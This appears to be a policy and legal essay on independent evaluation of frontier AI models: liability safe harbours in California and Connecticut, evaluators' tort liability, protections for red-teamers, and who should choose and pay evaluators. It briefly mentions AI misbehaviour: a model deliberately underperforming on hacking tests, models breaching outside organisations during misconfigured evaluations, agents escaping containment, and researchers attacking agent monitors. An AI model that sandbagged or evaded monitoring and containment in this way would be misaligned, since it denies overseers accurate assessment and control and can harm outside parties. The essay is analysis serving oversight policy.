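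California recognises two kinds of rebuttable presumption. The stronger kind requires the other side to persuade the jury that the presumed fact is false. The weaker kind disappears once the other side produces evidence that could support a finding against the presumed fact, and the jury then decides the issue without the presumption. SB 813's wording looks much more like the weaker kind. Someone suing for negligence already has to produce evidence of carelessness, so the presumption might have changed the outcome of very few cases.

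As it stood in June 2026, the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write minimum standards for complying with state law, and stricter voluntary ones. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists no liability protection among the bill's provisions. Fathom was still the sponsor and could still hope to become one of the official evaluators, which the bill now called IVOs.

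SB 813 passed, though some commentary that summer had described it as dead. The legislature dropped the commission and gave the work to the state's Government Operations Agency. The Senate agreed to the final text 37 to 0 on 30 August, and the governor signed it on 9 September 2026, according to the official text and history in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

The agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how evaluators can apply to become IVOs and what criteria they must meet. The law doesn't require any developer to hire one. In a lawsuit claiming that AI caused harm, an audit carried out to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

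The clause leaves developers in roughly the same position as the earthquake case did. A California judge would probably have let a developer mention a serious audit anyway, but the law at least removes any argument about whether the audit is relevant. It applies to both sides, so someone suing a developer can point out what the audit didn't cover. The law makes the fact that the audit took place relevant, but that doesn't make everything in the report admissible.

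### The clinic's lawsuit under each version

In one version of the dental clinic case, the developer knew from its own tests that the coding agent strayed outside its folder. An approved evaluator had certified the agent three months before the accident without testing for this problem. This version assumes that the court treats the records as property, because the 2025 versions of SB 813 covered only personal injury and property damage.

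Under the March 2025 version, the clinic loses even though it can prove that the developer knew about the fault, because the certificate gives the developer a complete defence. The clinic would need to show intentional misconduct, and releasing a product with a known fault usually falls short of that. The certificate would also protect an IT company that had installed the agent and ignored warnings about it.

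Under the May 2025 version, the court starts by presuming that the developer was careful, but it doesn't presume this of the IT company. Once the clinic produces the test results, the presumption probably falls away and the jury decides whether a careful developer would have released the agent. The clinic has a good chance of winning. Its main difficulty would be getting the test results. Without them, it might have little evidence to rebut the presumption, though its case would also be weak under ordinary negligence law.

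Under the law as enacted, the court makes no assumption about whether the developer took care. The developer can show the jury that it passed an audit, if the audit followed one of the state's standards. The clinic can reply that the auditor never checked whether the agent stayed in its folder, and that the developer already knew it didn't. The jury weighs all this, and the clinic has about the same chance of winning as it would have without SB 813.

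The certificate makes the biggest difference when the clinic's evidence is strongest. A developer that ignored its own test results would escape liability only under the first version. A careful developer that passed an audit would have a good defence under all three, though it would establish that defence sooner and more cheaply under the first.

### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut is testing a narrower version of the idea. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), signed in May, created a pilot programme in which the state's Department of Consumer Protection approves up to five IVOs to check AI models against standards for preventing injuries, property damage, privacy violations and other harms. The Senate amendment that added the pilot also removed a "safe harbor program" from the bill, according to OLR's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), an analysis by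 the legislature's research office.

Each applicant proposes its own definition of an acceptable level of risk and the measurements and targets for judging whether models meet it, and the department decides whether to approve the applicant. Hadfield and Clark wanted the government to set the goal and private regulators to find the best way of reaching it, but Connecticut asks the regulators to propose both.

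The state replaced the programme before it began. LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026) records that the governor signed another consumer protection bill on 2 June. That bill repeals the original section and substitutes a similar pilot running from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031, according to OLR's *An Act Concerning the Department of Consumer Protection's Recommendations Regarding Various Statutes* (2026). By OLR's description, both versions have the same rules on using a verification in court.

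A developer can use its verification as evidence only when a private person or business sues it for personal injury or property damage, and the lawsuit concerns a specific harm or risk that the state approved the IVO to verify. If the IVO had checked only whether the coding agent could help someone make a weapon, the clinic's jury would not hear about the verification. In California, the developer could mention any audit that followed a state standard, and the clinic would have to explain why the audit was irrelevant.

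A developer can't use the evidence at all if it:

- acted in a "wilful, wanton or reckless manner";
- materially misrepresented information to the IVO; or
- failed to carry out a correction that the IVO required.

These exceptions address many of the California committee's objections to immunity. The clinic's developer knew about the fault, so it might well be found reckless and lose the benefit of its verification. The rule about corrections also gives the IVO some of the leverage that supporters of protection want. But a judge might have to decide whether the developer was reckless before the jury could hear about the verification, and in the clinic's case recklessness is most of the dispute.

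The original act was badly worded on this point. It said the evidence rules "shall not apply" to a developer that had done one of these things. Read literally, that would also remove the ban on using the evidence against the state, which would benefit a reckless company. In its April analysis of the bill, OLR took the exceptions to mean that the evidence was inadmissible, which is almost certainly what the legislators intended.

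If Connecticut's attorney general or a state agency brings an enforcement action, the developer can't use its verification as evidence, and the verification creates no presumption or defence. The state can therefore approve an IVO without giving a legal argument to companies it later sues. California's clause has no such exclusion, so a developer facing a public nuisance claim from the state, as OpenAI is now, could argue that an audit under SB 813 was relevant to its defence.

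The department has to evaluate the pilot by 31 December 2028, only 15 months after the new start date. By then it should know how many developers signed up and whether they thought it was worth the effort. It is unlikely to have seen many lawsuits in which a jury heard about a verification, so it will have little evidence of the programme's effect in court.

### Whether developers need the inducement

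The case for protection assumes that developers won't accept demanding outside checks without it. In 2025, three trade associations, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 813 even while it still offered near-total immunity, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were unclear, and TechNet preferred to build on established standards bodies. Both also objected to industry's exclusion from the MROs. These groups represent many businesses that would never train a frontier model, so their opposition doesn't show that a frontier developer would have refused protection in exchange for outside checks.

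Frontier developers have since accepted compulsory checks that offer them no protection. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported Illinois's SB 315, which requires annual audits. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Clark's company, Anthropic, went further and proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of models that failed safety tests. Clark's original plan with Hadfield had also been compulsory.

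Large developers have reason to prefer a compulsory audit rule because it also binds their competitors and because they can afford an audit more easily than a small company can. A small developer with no legal obligation to hire an evaluator might still need an incentive to do so. A company that supports an audit law may also not be frank with its auditors, and protection could still help by encouraging it to be.

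A proposal in Congress also revives IVOs without the voluntary bargain. The Assembly committee's analysis describes the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested ChatGPT Agent, would license IVOs and set their conflict-of-interest rules. Large frontier developers would have to hire an IVO twice a year to check that they were complying with the act and that their safety frameworks were adequate. They would also have to give it unredacted documents and access to staff.

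The committee's description mentions no legal protection for developers that pass. According to the description, the Center could refer matters arising from an audit to the US Attorney General for enforcement.

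## The view that evaluators should answer for their own work

Laws that California and Connecticut passed in 2026 let a developer use an outside evaluation to defend itself in court. An evaluation deserves that weight only if the evaluator would have spoken up about a dangerous model. Evaluators who speak up risk losing business, because a disappointed developer can hire someone else next time. Unless they face consequences for careless approvals, they have an incentive to approve whatever the developer shows them.

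Supporters of this view want the law to give evaluators a duty of care to the people who depend on their work, and to make them pay compensation if they breach it. Evaluators already have some reason to protect their reputations, but reputation works slowly. A dangerous model may do no visible harm for months or years, and until then a careless evaluator looks just like a careful one. The people who depend on the evaluation can't check it themselves. A hospital that buys a model, for example, can't repeat weeks of tests or read the developer's internal logs.

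The argument is stronger if developers get a safe harbour, because a certificate that stopped victims from suing the developer could leave the certifier as the only company with a legal reason to be careful.

No court appears to have decided whether an AI evaluator owes a legal duty to strangers, so the nearest law comes from cases about accountants, safety consultants, a magazine and a certifier of breast implants. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator to test whether a new model can break into computer networks. The evaluator runs the model without the hacking tools an attacker would give it, and reports no dangerous ability. The developer releases the model, and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's systems. A patient suffers a brain injury because the staff can't see her test results, and the hospital loses millions from cancelled operations.

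### Careless safety work

The patient's best claim rests on section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which covers people who take on safety work for somebody else. The Restatement is an influential summary of American judge-made law by the American Law Institute, and California's courts accept this rule.

In *Peredia v. HR Mobile Services* (2018), the California Court of Appeal applied the rule to a consultant that a dairy paid $24,000 a year for help with matters including workplace safety. In August 2012 the consultant inspected the site and ran a training session that covered tractors. Four weeks later a tractor ran over and killed a 19-year-old worker. The trial court threw out his parents' lawsuit, but the appeals court revived it and set out what they had to prove:

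1. The consultant undertook to provide services to the dairy.
2. It should have recognised that the workers needed those services for their protection.
3. It failed to take reasonable care.
4. Its carelessness led to physical harm.
5. The carelessness increased the risk, or the consultant was performing a duty that the dairy owed its workers, or the dairy or the workers relied on the consultant.

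The consultant argued that it had only assisted the dairy, which kept its own responsibility for safety. American courts disagree about this defence: some hold a safety inspector liable only if its work replaced the employer's own, while others ask whether the employer handed over any part of the job. The California court took the second, broader approach for independent consultants working for pay. It also held that a consultant can owe workers a duty even though the employer's duty is non-delegable. A developer could therefore stay fully responsible for a release while its evaluator was responsible too. The court didn't decide whether the consultant had been careless or exactly what it had agreed to do.

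The injured patient could probably prove the first two points against the evaluator, since testing a model's hacking ability largely protects potential victims. The missing tools are good evidence of carelessness. She would struggle to prove the fifth point, that the bad test increased the risk, because it left the model as dangerous as before. She would do better to argue that the evaluator was carrying out part of the developer's own duty to test, or that the developer relied on the result. An email showing that the launch depended on the test would be valuable evidence. The evaluator would blame the criminal, but that defence is weak because the evaluator was hired to look for criminal uses.

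Section 324A wouldn't help the hospital recover its lost income, because it covers only physical harm to people and their property.

The rule has other limits. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), California's supreme court rejected a claim by women with silicone breast implants against companies that had provided toxicology research to the subsidiary that made the implants. The court held that careless research posed no foreseeable risk of physical harm to the women. An evaluator that wrote a general hacking benchmark years before the model existed could make the same argument. In *Roe v. Kansas Dept. of SRS*, the Kansas Court of Appeals held that the rule doesn't cover work done purely for one's own purposes, which would probably protect an academic who tests a public model for a paper. The rule does cover unpaid services, so a non-profit that tests a model for the developer free of charge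 isn't exempt.

An evaluator's responsibility therefore depends largely on what it agreed to examine. In March 2026 one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues write that the test covered only a subset of those systems. If a flaw in one of the others later let an agent do damage, METR could fairly say that it had never agreed to test that system. An evaluator can protect itself by writing down what it isn't testing.

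### Financial loss from a misleading report

Someone who loses money by relying on false information that was carelessly supplied may have a claim for negligent misrepresentation. Section 552 of the Restatement limits this claim to people whom the supplier meant to guide, or knew that its client meant to guide, and to the kind of transaction the supplier had in mind.

Courts drew these limits largely to protect accountants. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), auditors had approved the accounts of a company that was secretly insolvent, and a firm had lent it $165,000. The auditors had supplied 32 copies of their opinion, knowing that the company would show them to people it did business with. New York's highest court still rejected the lender's negligence claim. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that one mistake could make accountants liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time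 to an indeterminate class". Nine years earlier, the same court had upheld a claim against a public weigher who gave a buyer of beans a wrong certificate, because the weigher had prepared it for that buyer.

The California Supreme Court took a middle course in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992). Investors had lost their money in Osborne Computer after Arthur Young approved accounts showing a small profit. An expert witness found more than 40 failings in the audit and thought the company had lost over $3 million that year. One of Arthur Young's senior auditors had found $1.3 million in unrecorded liabilities, but his superiors rejected his advice to warn the board about weak accounting controls. A jury awarded the investors about $4.3 million for negligence.

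The court reversed the award and held that auditors owe a general duty of care only to their client. Other people can sue for negligent misrepresentation if section 552 covers them, and a wider group can sue for fraud. The court reasoned that auditors depend on the client for information and could face liability far out of proportion to their fault, often as the only defendant with money left. It also reasoned that investors can protect themselves by commissioning their own audit.

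That last point doesn't apply to the patient, who had never heard of the evaluator and couldn't have commissioned anything. A court made the same distinction in an opinion included in Harvard's *Economic Harm*. It applied ordinary negligence principles when a professional's carelessness injures a third party, but not when the third party only loses money.

The hospital can't use section 552 because it never relied on the report. An insurer could sue if it insured the developer after reading the report and the evaluator knew that the developer wanted the report for that purpose. If the developer had simply posted the report on its website, the insurer would be one reader among thousands and would probably lose. Under this rule, an evaluator takes on the least liability for its public reports, even though those benefit the public most.

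Justice Joyce Kennard's dissent in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* stressed that Arthur Young had printed 100 copies of its opinion for the company it audited, and that a reasonably careful audit would have found the errors. New Jersey's supreme court had already gone further in *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983), letting people sue if the auditor should have foreseen that the company would give them the accounts for a proper business purpose. The court expected auditors to review accounts more thoroughly and pass on the cost. Few states have followed New Jersey, but its reasoning is close to what supporters of evaluator liability want.

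Misrepresentation also requires a false statement, so the wording of the report matters. In the example, it would be false to write "This model cannot attack networks", but true to write "We found no such ability in 40 hours of testing without specialist tools", and the developer could see from the second version how little to rely on the result. Careful wording gives less protection under section 324A, where the court asks how well the evaluator did the work it took on.

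### Seals and certificates

Some evaluators go beyond reporting and endorse a product. In 1966 a California woman was badly hurt when she slipped on her kitchen floor in shoes she had bought that day. The shoes carried the Good Housekeeping seal, so she sued the magazine's publisher. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), the California Court of Appeal let her claim for negligent misrepresentation go ahead. It reasoned that the publisher had endorsed the shoes for its own profit and owed buyers ordinary care in awarding the seal.

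The seal promised only replacement or a refund, but the court held that this didn't limit what an injured buyer could claim. It refused to hold the publisher liable unless it had been careless, because someone who checks samples can't answer for every defective pair. The woman still had to prove at trial that the publisher hadn't tested the shoes properly.

The court relied partly on section 311 of the Restatement, which covers physical harm caused when someone acts on false information that was given carelessly. It also covers harm to third parties if the person who gave the information should have expected the action to endanger them. The patient could argue that the developer released the model because of the false report, and that the evaluator should have foreseen the danger to people like her. She wouldn't need to have seen the report herself.

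California's courts haven't extended *Hanberry* very far. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), an appeals court distinguished *Hanberry* and upheld the dismissal of a claim against a magazine over a product it had advertised. An AI evaluator that sells a "tested for safety" badge looks like Good Housekeeping in *Hanberry*, but an evaluator whose findings a developer quotes in an advertisement without permission doesn't.

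The largest dispute over a certifier's liability came from France. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with a cheap, unapproved silicone gel. It had hired the German company TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system for the certification it needed to sell the implants in Europe. TÜV checked PIP's premises 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach, according to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. The fraud came out after France's medicines regulator inspected PIP in March 2010. PIP went bankrupt, and many of the women sued TÜV.

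One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV for €40,000 in the German courts, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud by looking at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that certifiers have no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But once there is evidence that a device may break the rules, they must take all necessary steps. The court also held that certifiers' work is meant to protect patients, but it left national law to determine when a patient can sue.

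French judges disagreed for years about whether TÜV had missed such evidence. An appeals court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015, but the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, quashed that ruling. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) later announced the first appeal ruling that held TÜV liable. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), the court found that TÜV should have noticed an obvious mismatch between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants PIP made. It awarded €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women. After a Paris court also found TÜV partly liable that year, TÜV's lawyer told Le Quotidien du Médecin that the decision contradicted the EU court's ruling and one from Versailles.

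The Cour de cassation confirmed TÜV's liability in May 2023. In one of its rulings that day, the court (2023) pointed out that the accounts TÜV's auditors could see recorded too little authorised gel to make the implants, and none in 2004, a warning sign that justified a surprise visit. In another, it faulted a lower court for tracing the effects of TÜV's failings back to 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have spotted the mismatch in November 2004. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that a group of 13 women had by then won an average of €16,555 each.

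A court could easily apply the French approach to an AI evaluator. TÜV lost because the clue was in records its auditors could already see. The evaluator in the example had no reason to search the developer's emails, but if the new model had scored far worse at hacking than its predecessor while improving at everything else, a careful evaluator would have asked whether the tools were missing or the model was deliberately underperforming.

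### When the test itself does the damage

An evaluator's duty is clearest when it runs the model itself and the model attacks a company during the test. That company can then bring an ordinary negligence claim against the evaluator for its operation of the model, without any special rule about reports or certificates.

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Charnock and colleagues attribute incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI in which agents reached outside systems to weaknesses in the developers' monitoring and containment. On this account the developers were mainly at fault, since they decide how to contain their agents and who monitors them.

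If an outside firm builds the test environment, both the firm and the developer can be at fault. The firm has to make sure that an environment described as sealed is sealed. The developer has to warn the firm about how the model behaves, and check the arrangements before handing over a model without its usual safeguards. The developer's approval of the set-up doesn't excuse the firm. In *Peredia*, the court explained that agents answer for their own wrongs even when they follow instructions, but not for the wrongs of whoever hired them. The company that the model attacked could sue both, leaving them to settle between themselves who left the connection open.

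If the developer hosts the test and gives the evaluator only a login, most of the duty to contain the model stays with the developer. Embedded assessments work largely this way. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, they spent six days at OpenAI, couldn't query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. It would be hard to blame them for a later escape from OpenAI's systems. They could still have misled people if their report had exaggerated how much they could check.

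### Dividing the bill

When several careless parties cause one injury, many American states make them jointly and severally liable, so the victim can collect the whole award from any one of them. A party that pays more than its share can then claim contribution from the others. If one of them has no money, the others bear the loss instead of the victim.

Since 1986 California has applied this rule only to economic losses such as medical bills and lost wages. For pain and suffering, each defendant pays only its own share. Suppose a jury awards the patient $2 million for economic losses and $3 million for pain and suffering, and finds the developer 75% at fault and the evaluator 25%. She could collect the entire $2 million from the evaluator, plus a quarter of the $3 million, for a total of $2.75 million. The evaluator could then claim $1.5 million back from the developer. If the evaluator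 went bankrupt, the developer would owe her $4.25 million and she would lose the other $750,000. The jury could also assign part of the blame to the criminal, which would reduce what both companies owed for pain and suffering.

In the accounting and implant cases, the victims pursued the auditor because its client had gone bankrupt. Frontier developers are usually much richer than their evaluators, so the patient would normally collect from the developer, and making evaluators liable would add little to her compensation. The case for liability depends mainly on whether it would make evaluators more careful.

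Contracts can move the cost between developer and evaluator without taking away a stranger's right to sue. In an indemnity, one party promises to cover the other's liability. If the developer had indemnified the evaluator, it would pay the evaluator's 25% as well as its own share, and if the evaluator had indemnified the developer, it could owe the developer's 75%. A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other, often to the size of the fee. It wouldn't bind the patient, who never agreed to it, just as the refund promise on the seal didn't bind the injured buyer in *Hanberry*.

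Developers and evaluators generally keep their contracts private. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing on legal protections, access rights, security rules and guarantees of independence before an assessment starts, and they suggest contract templates to save time. A full indemnity from the developer would let small evaluators take on risky work, but it would also remove much of the financial pressure that supporters of evaluator liability want to create. The developer could instead cover losses from ordinary mistakes and leave the evaluator to pay for those caused by its gross negligence or dishonesty.

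### What liability might do to evaluation

Small evaluators couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Once a claim is large enough to bankrupt an evaluator, making it ten times larger gives the evaluator no further reason to be careful. Insurance would help with smaller accidents but perhaps not with a catastrophic one, as Anthropic has reportedly warned.

Fear of lawsuits could also make reports less useful. An evaluator might list its measurements but refuse to say whether the model is dangerous, which is what the people deciding on the release most need to know. It might avoid testing for biological weapons risks, since one mistake there could ruin it. In *Bily*, the California Supreme Court worried that auditors would withdraw from young industries where companies often fail, because they would expect to be sued however careful they had been.

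This objection depends on whether courts can tell careful work from careless work. The court quoted the legal scholar Daniel Fischel, who argued that liability encourages care only to the extent that careful people are less likely to be held liable. Accountants had a guide to their auditing standards of more than 1,000 pages, and the court still thought that few audits would survive scrutiny in hindsight. AI evaluators have much less guidance. Two competent teams could disagree about which tools to give a model or how many attempts to allow it.

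Audit standards under SB 813 may eventually give courts a firmer basis for judging an evaluator's work. Supporters of liability can point out that some courts have held safety consultants to a duty of care since at least the 1980s, and that businesses can still hire such consultants. Neither side has much evidence, though. The court in *Bily* complained that it had seen no data proving that wider liability improves audits, but it relied on academic argument for its own prediction that wider liability would make audits scarcer.

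The threat of losing a government licence could also keep evaluators careful. Revoking a licence would not compensate the patient, but she could still recover damages from the developer unless a safe harbour protected it.

### Protecting the testers

A researcher who breaks a chatbot's safeguards risks a lawsuit for breaching the developer's terms of use and, on some readings, may also be violating a law against computer hacking. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where many speakers wanted safe harbours to protect evaluators from these risks. Deb Raji, who has audited AI systems, listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the obstacles auditors face.

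People who test ordinary software already have some protection from legal action. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law over good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harming anyone, and use what they learn mainly to make that type of product safer. Many companies also promise not to sue researchers who stay within published limits, report flaws privately and allow time to fix them.

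Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council told the workshop that these protections might not cover research into bias, discrimination or harmful outputs. He also said that real examples of legal threats deterring research would help the case for reform, which suggests that advocates had few. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that a flaw in an AI model may also affect every business that has built a product on it. Testers of ordinary software have rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when, but nobody has settled who should hear first about a flaw in an AI model.

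*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith or suspend their accounts. A developer that could decide for itself who acted in good faith, or set the time allowed for repairs, could use these conditions to hold back an embarrassing finding.

A developer that offers evaluators a safe harbour can promise only not to bring its own claims against them. If a researcher tests a model within the agreed limits but carelessly leaves it connected to the internet, and it wrecks a stranger's website, the stranger can still sue her. The safe harbour is therefore compatible with making evaluators answer to their victims. Shielding evaluators from these lawsuits too would probably take a statute, which would leave victims without a claim against them.

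## The view that developers should not choose or pay their evaluators

A developer that hires an evaluator can decide not to hire it again, which puts pressure on the evaluator. On this view, neither making evaluators liable for careless work nor protecting developers that pass removes that pressure, so someone else has to choose the evaluator and control its pay.

Suppose an evaluator with $5 million in assets earns $2 million a year from one developer and has doubts about the developer's new model. If it reports them, it estimates a one-in-five chance of losing the work, an expected loss of $400,000 in the first year alone. If it plays them down, it estimates a one-in-a-hundred chance that the model will cause a disaster and a court will hold the evaluator liable. Victims can't collect more than the evaluator's $5 million, so its expected loss is at most $50,000. With that difference, even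 an honest evaluator might persuade itself that its doubts were minor.

A safe harbour that protects developers who pass an evaluation can give them more reason to look for a lenient evaluator, because a pass becomes more valuable. A certifier can insist on fixes only if the developer can't get the same certificate from a rival. The law professor Gabriel Weil adds, in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), that a safe harbour encourages developers to do only what earns the protection, rather than reduce risk by any cost-effective means.

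Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that developers keep working with them, according to CalMatters. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit, used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI provided this access free. METR has still published unwelcome findings about OpenAI. But an evaluator that can't work without the developer's permission has a reason to be tactful even if the developer doesn't pay it, so changing who pays would not be enough to remove the pressure.

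### Whether competition rewards good testing

Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, thinks a market of evaluators can work if the government supervises it. He and Gillian Hadfield argued in Fortune (2026) that AI companies shouldn't decide for themselves what counts as passing, just as Boeing isn't the only judge of whether its planes are ready to fly. In a Fathom statement supporting the FRONTIER Act, Freedman called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill, introduced in July 2026, succeeds the Great American AI Act draft and keeps its compulsory IVO audits. Freedman expects competing evaluators to improve their methods faster than legislators could rewrite rules.

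The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, replies that the market would reward speed and low cost instead. A developer needs only one certificate, which any licensed evaluator can issue. An evaluator that tests more thoroughly than the government's minimum takes longer, charges more and finds more problems, and most clients would rather avoid all three. The private regulator in Hadfield and Clark's version could at least impose penalties, but Scholl points out that in Fathom's version its only real sanction is to refuse the certificate and lose the client.

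Scholl's main example is the credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid them to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. The government had approved the agencies, much as it would license IVOs. Any penalty for a bad rating was years away and too small to threaten the agency, while a strict agency lost business at once. Scholl also doubts that AI customers would demand strict testing. Someone buying a building wants it to survive a fire, but someone buying an AI agent may not care much about the strangers it could harm.

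Fathom answers that the government would revoke the licences of lenient evaluators. It also accepts, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, that only government can set mandatory baselines for everyone. Weil objects that the government would need the expertise it is supposed to lack, a difficulty that Hadfield and Clark's plan also faces. He overstates this a little, since checking a sample of evaluations takes fewer experts than carrying them all out. But the agency would still need some very good experts who were willing to take a licence away from a firm that several powerful companies liked.

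Several designs would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer:

| Design | Who appoints the evaluator | Who pays | Who sees the report | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State assignment | State officials, from a list of licensed evaluators | The developer, through fees | The state, in full | The developer, subject to state standards and emergency orders |
| Levy or pooled fund | The body that runs the fund | Developers jointly | Whoever the fund's rules name | The developer |
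| Government evaluator | The government, using its own staff | Taxpayers | The government and usually the developer; the public sees some of it | The developer |
| Mandatory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer, and regulators through required disclosures | The developer, if it can get cover |

In all of these designs, the developer still decides whether to release the model. The designs change what information the developer receives and how easily it can ignore that information.

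### California's recommendations

On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by California's Government Operations Agency, which is also responsible for carrying out SB 813. The agency consulted the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Hadfield. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release, gives the main recommendations, and CalMatters describes others. Together they would work roughly as follows:

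1. The state sets baseline standards for safety, security and transparency.
2. It licenses evaluators, and can revoke the licence of any that lacks independence or technical expertise.
3. Developers must undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.
4. The state considers having its officials assign evaluations, so that developers no longer hire evaluators themselves.

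The agency recommends mandatory verification outright, but its fourth step asks the state only to "consider" assigning evaluators. Legislators could therefore adopt most of the package and still let developers choose their evaluators, which would leave the problem Saurous described in place.

Developers would also continue to pay their evaluators. The agency recommends a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, a public cloud-computing project, not to the evaluators.

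Under California's proposal, evaluators would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency. This would be a large change, because developers now usually see the findings first and negotiate what the public can read. Evaluators would find it harder to hide a serious problem if regulators had the full findings.

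The state could also order an immediate shutdown if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or of a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. The order would take effect before court review, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. CalMatters describes the power as a last resort for cases where a company refuses to act. The press release doesn't explain what would happen if an evaluator failed a model that posed no imminent threat, and most disputed releases would probably involve such models.

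None of this becomes law unless the legislature passes it, and members can introduce bills from 7 December. California currently has no power to shut down a model in this way. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", a phrase that does not mention assigning evaluators. The scope is also unsettled, since the press release says the standards would cover all AI companies, while Anadolu's account refers only to major developers.

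Having a third party assign evaluators has failed politically before. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board choose which credit-rating agency would give the first rating to certain complex securities. The final law ordered a study instead, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the scheme.

Scholl instead objects that random assignment destroys the competition that was supposed to improve testing. If every licensed evaluator gets the same share of the work, none gains by being better. The state could give more work to evaluators that found flaws others had missed, but they would then compete to impress the state, which would again need officials who could recognise good testing.

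There may also be too few evaluators to choose from. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes the field as growing but still young. OpenAI has already signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for its embedded assessments, and ITPro reports that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers. If California assigned one of these organisations to examine OpenAI, the evaluator would be judging a company it also worked with. The state could ban such ties for a period before and after an assignment, but it might then have no qualified evaluators left.

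An official who had to find an evaluator, clear its conflicts of interest and arrange secure access would also have struggled to keep up with GPT-6 Astra, which went from first warning to launch in under a month. Opponents would say the delay obstructs innovation, but supporters could reasonably reply that a month was too short anyway. Delay would be hardest to defend for small updates that fix security flaws, so the state would need a rule for letting those through.

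### A levy or a shared fund

Under a levy, developers pay into a common fund and the body that runs the fund hires the evaluators. No single developer can then stop an evaluator's income by refusing to renew a contract.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, applies this idea at the federal level, proposing a clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from industry and assign auditors to audits. A plan in Tech Policy Press would give the job to an independent non-profit, partly because competitors that pool their money can face antitrust problems. The plan's precedent is the AI Safety Fund, which the non-profit Meridian Institute initially ran. The proposed non-profit would also set minimum qualifications for evaluators, such as good internal security and experience of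 attacking models to find weaknesses.

The clearinghouse's reliance on a voluntary fee is a weakness. A few companies train most frontier models, so the fund might depend on two or three of them for most of its income. If one threatened to leave after a harsh report, the fund's managers would face much the same pressure as an evaluator does now. A compulsory levy, perhaps based on the computing power used in training, would solve this, but it would need legislation. The fund's evaluators would also need a legal right of access, or a developer could pay the levy and refuse them access.

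Garcia and Siegel Singh chose a clearinghouse partly because they expect US agencies to become less independent. They cite the Supreme Court cases *Loper Bright*, which ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies on unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, which concerns the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission. A clearinghouse under direct government oversight would still be exposed to politics, because whoever appointed its managers could influence which auditors got the work.

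### Government evaluators

A government can also employ the testers. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI in the United States both test frontier models, mainly under voluntary agreements with developers. They don't need developers' money, but they need their cooperation to get access to a model before release.

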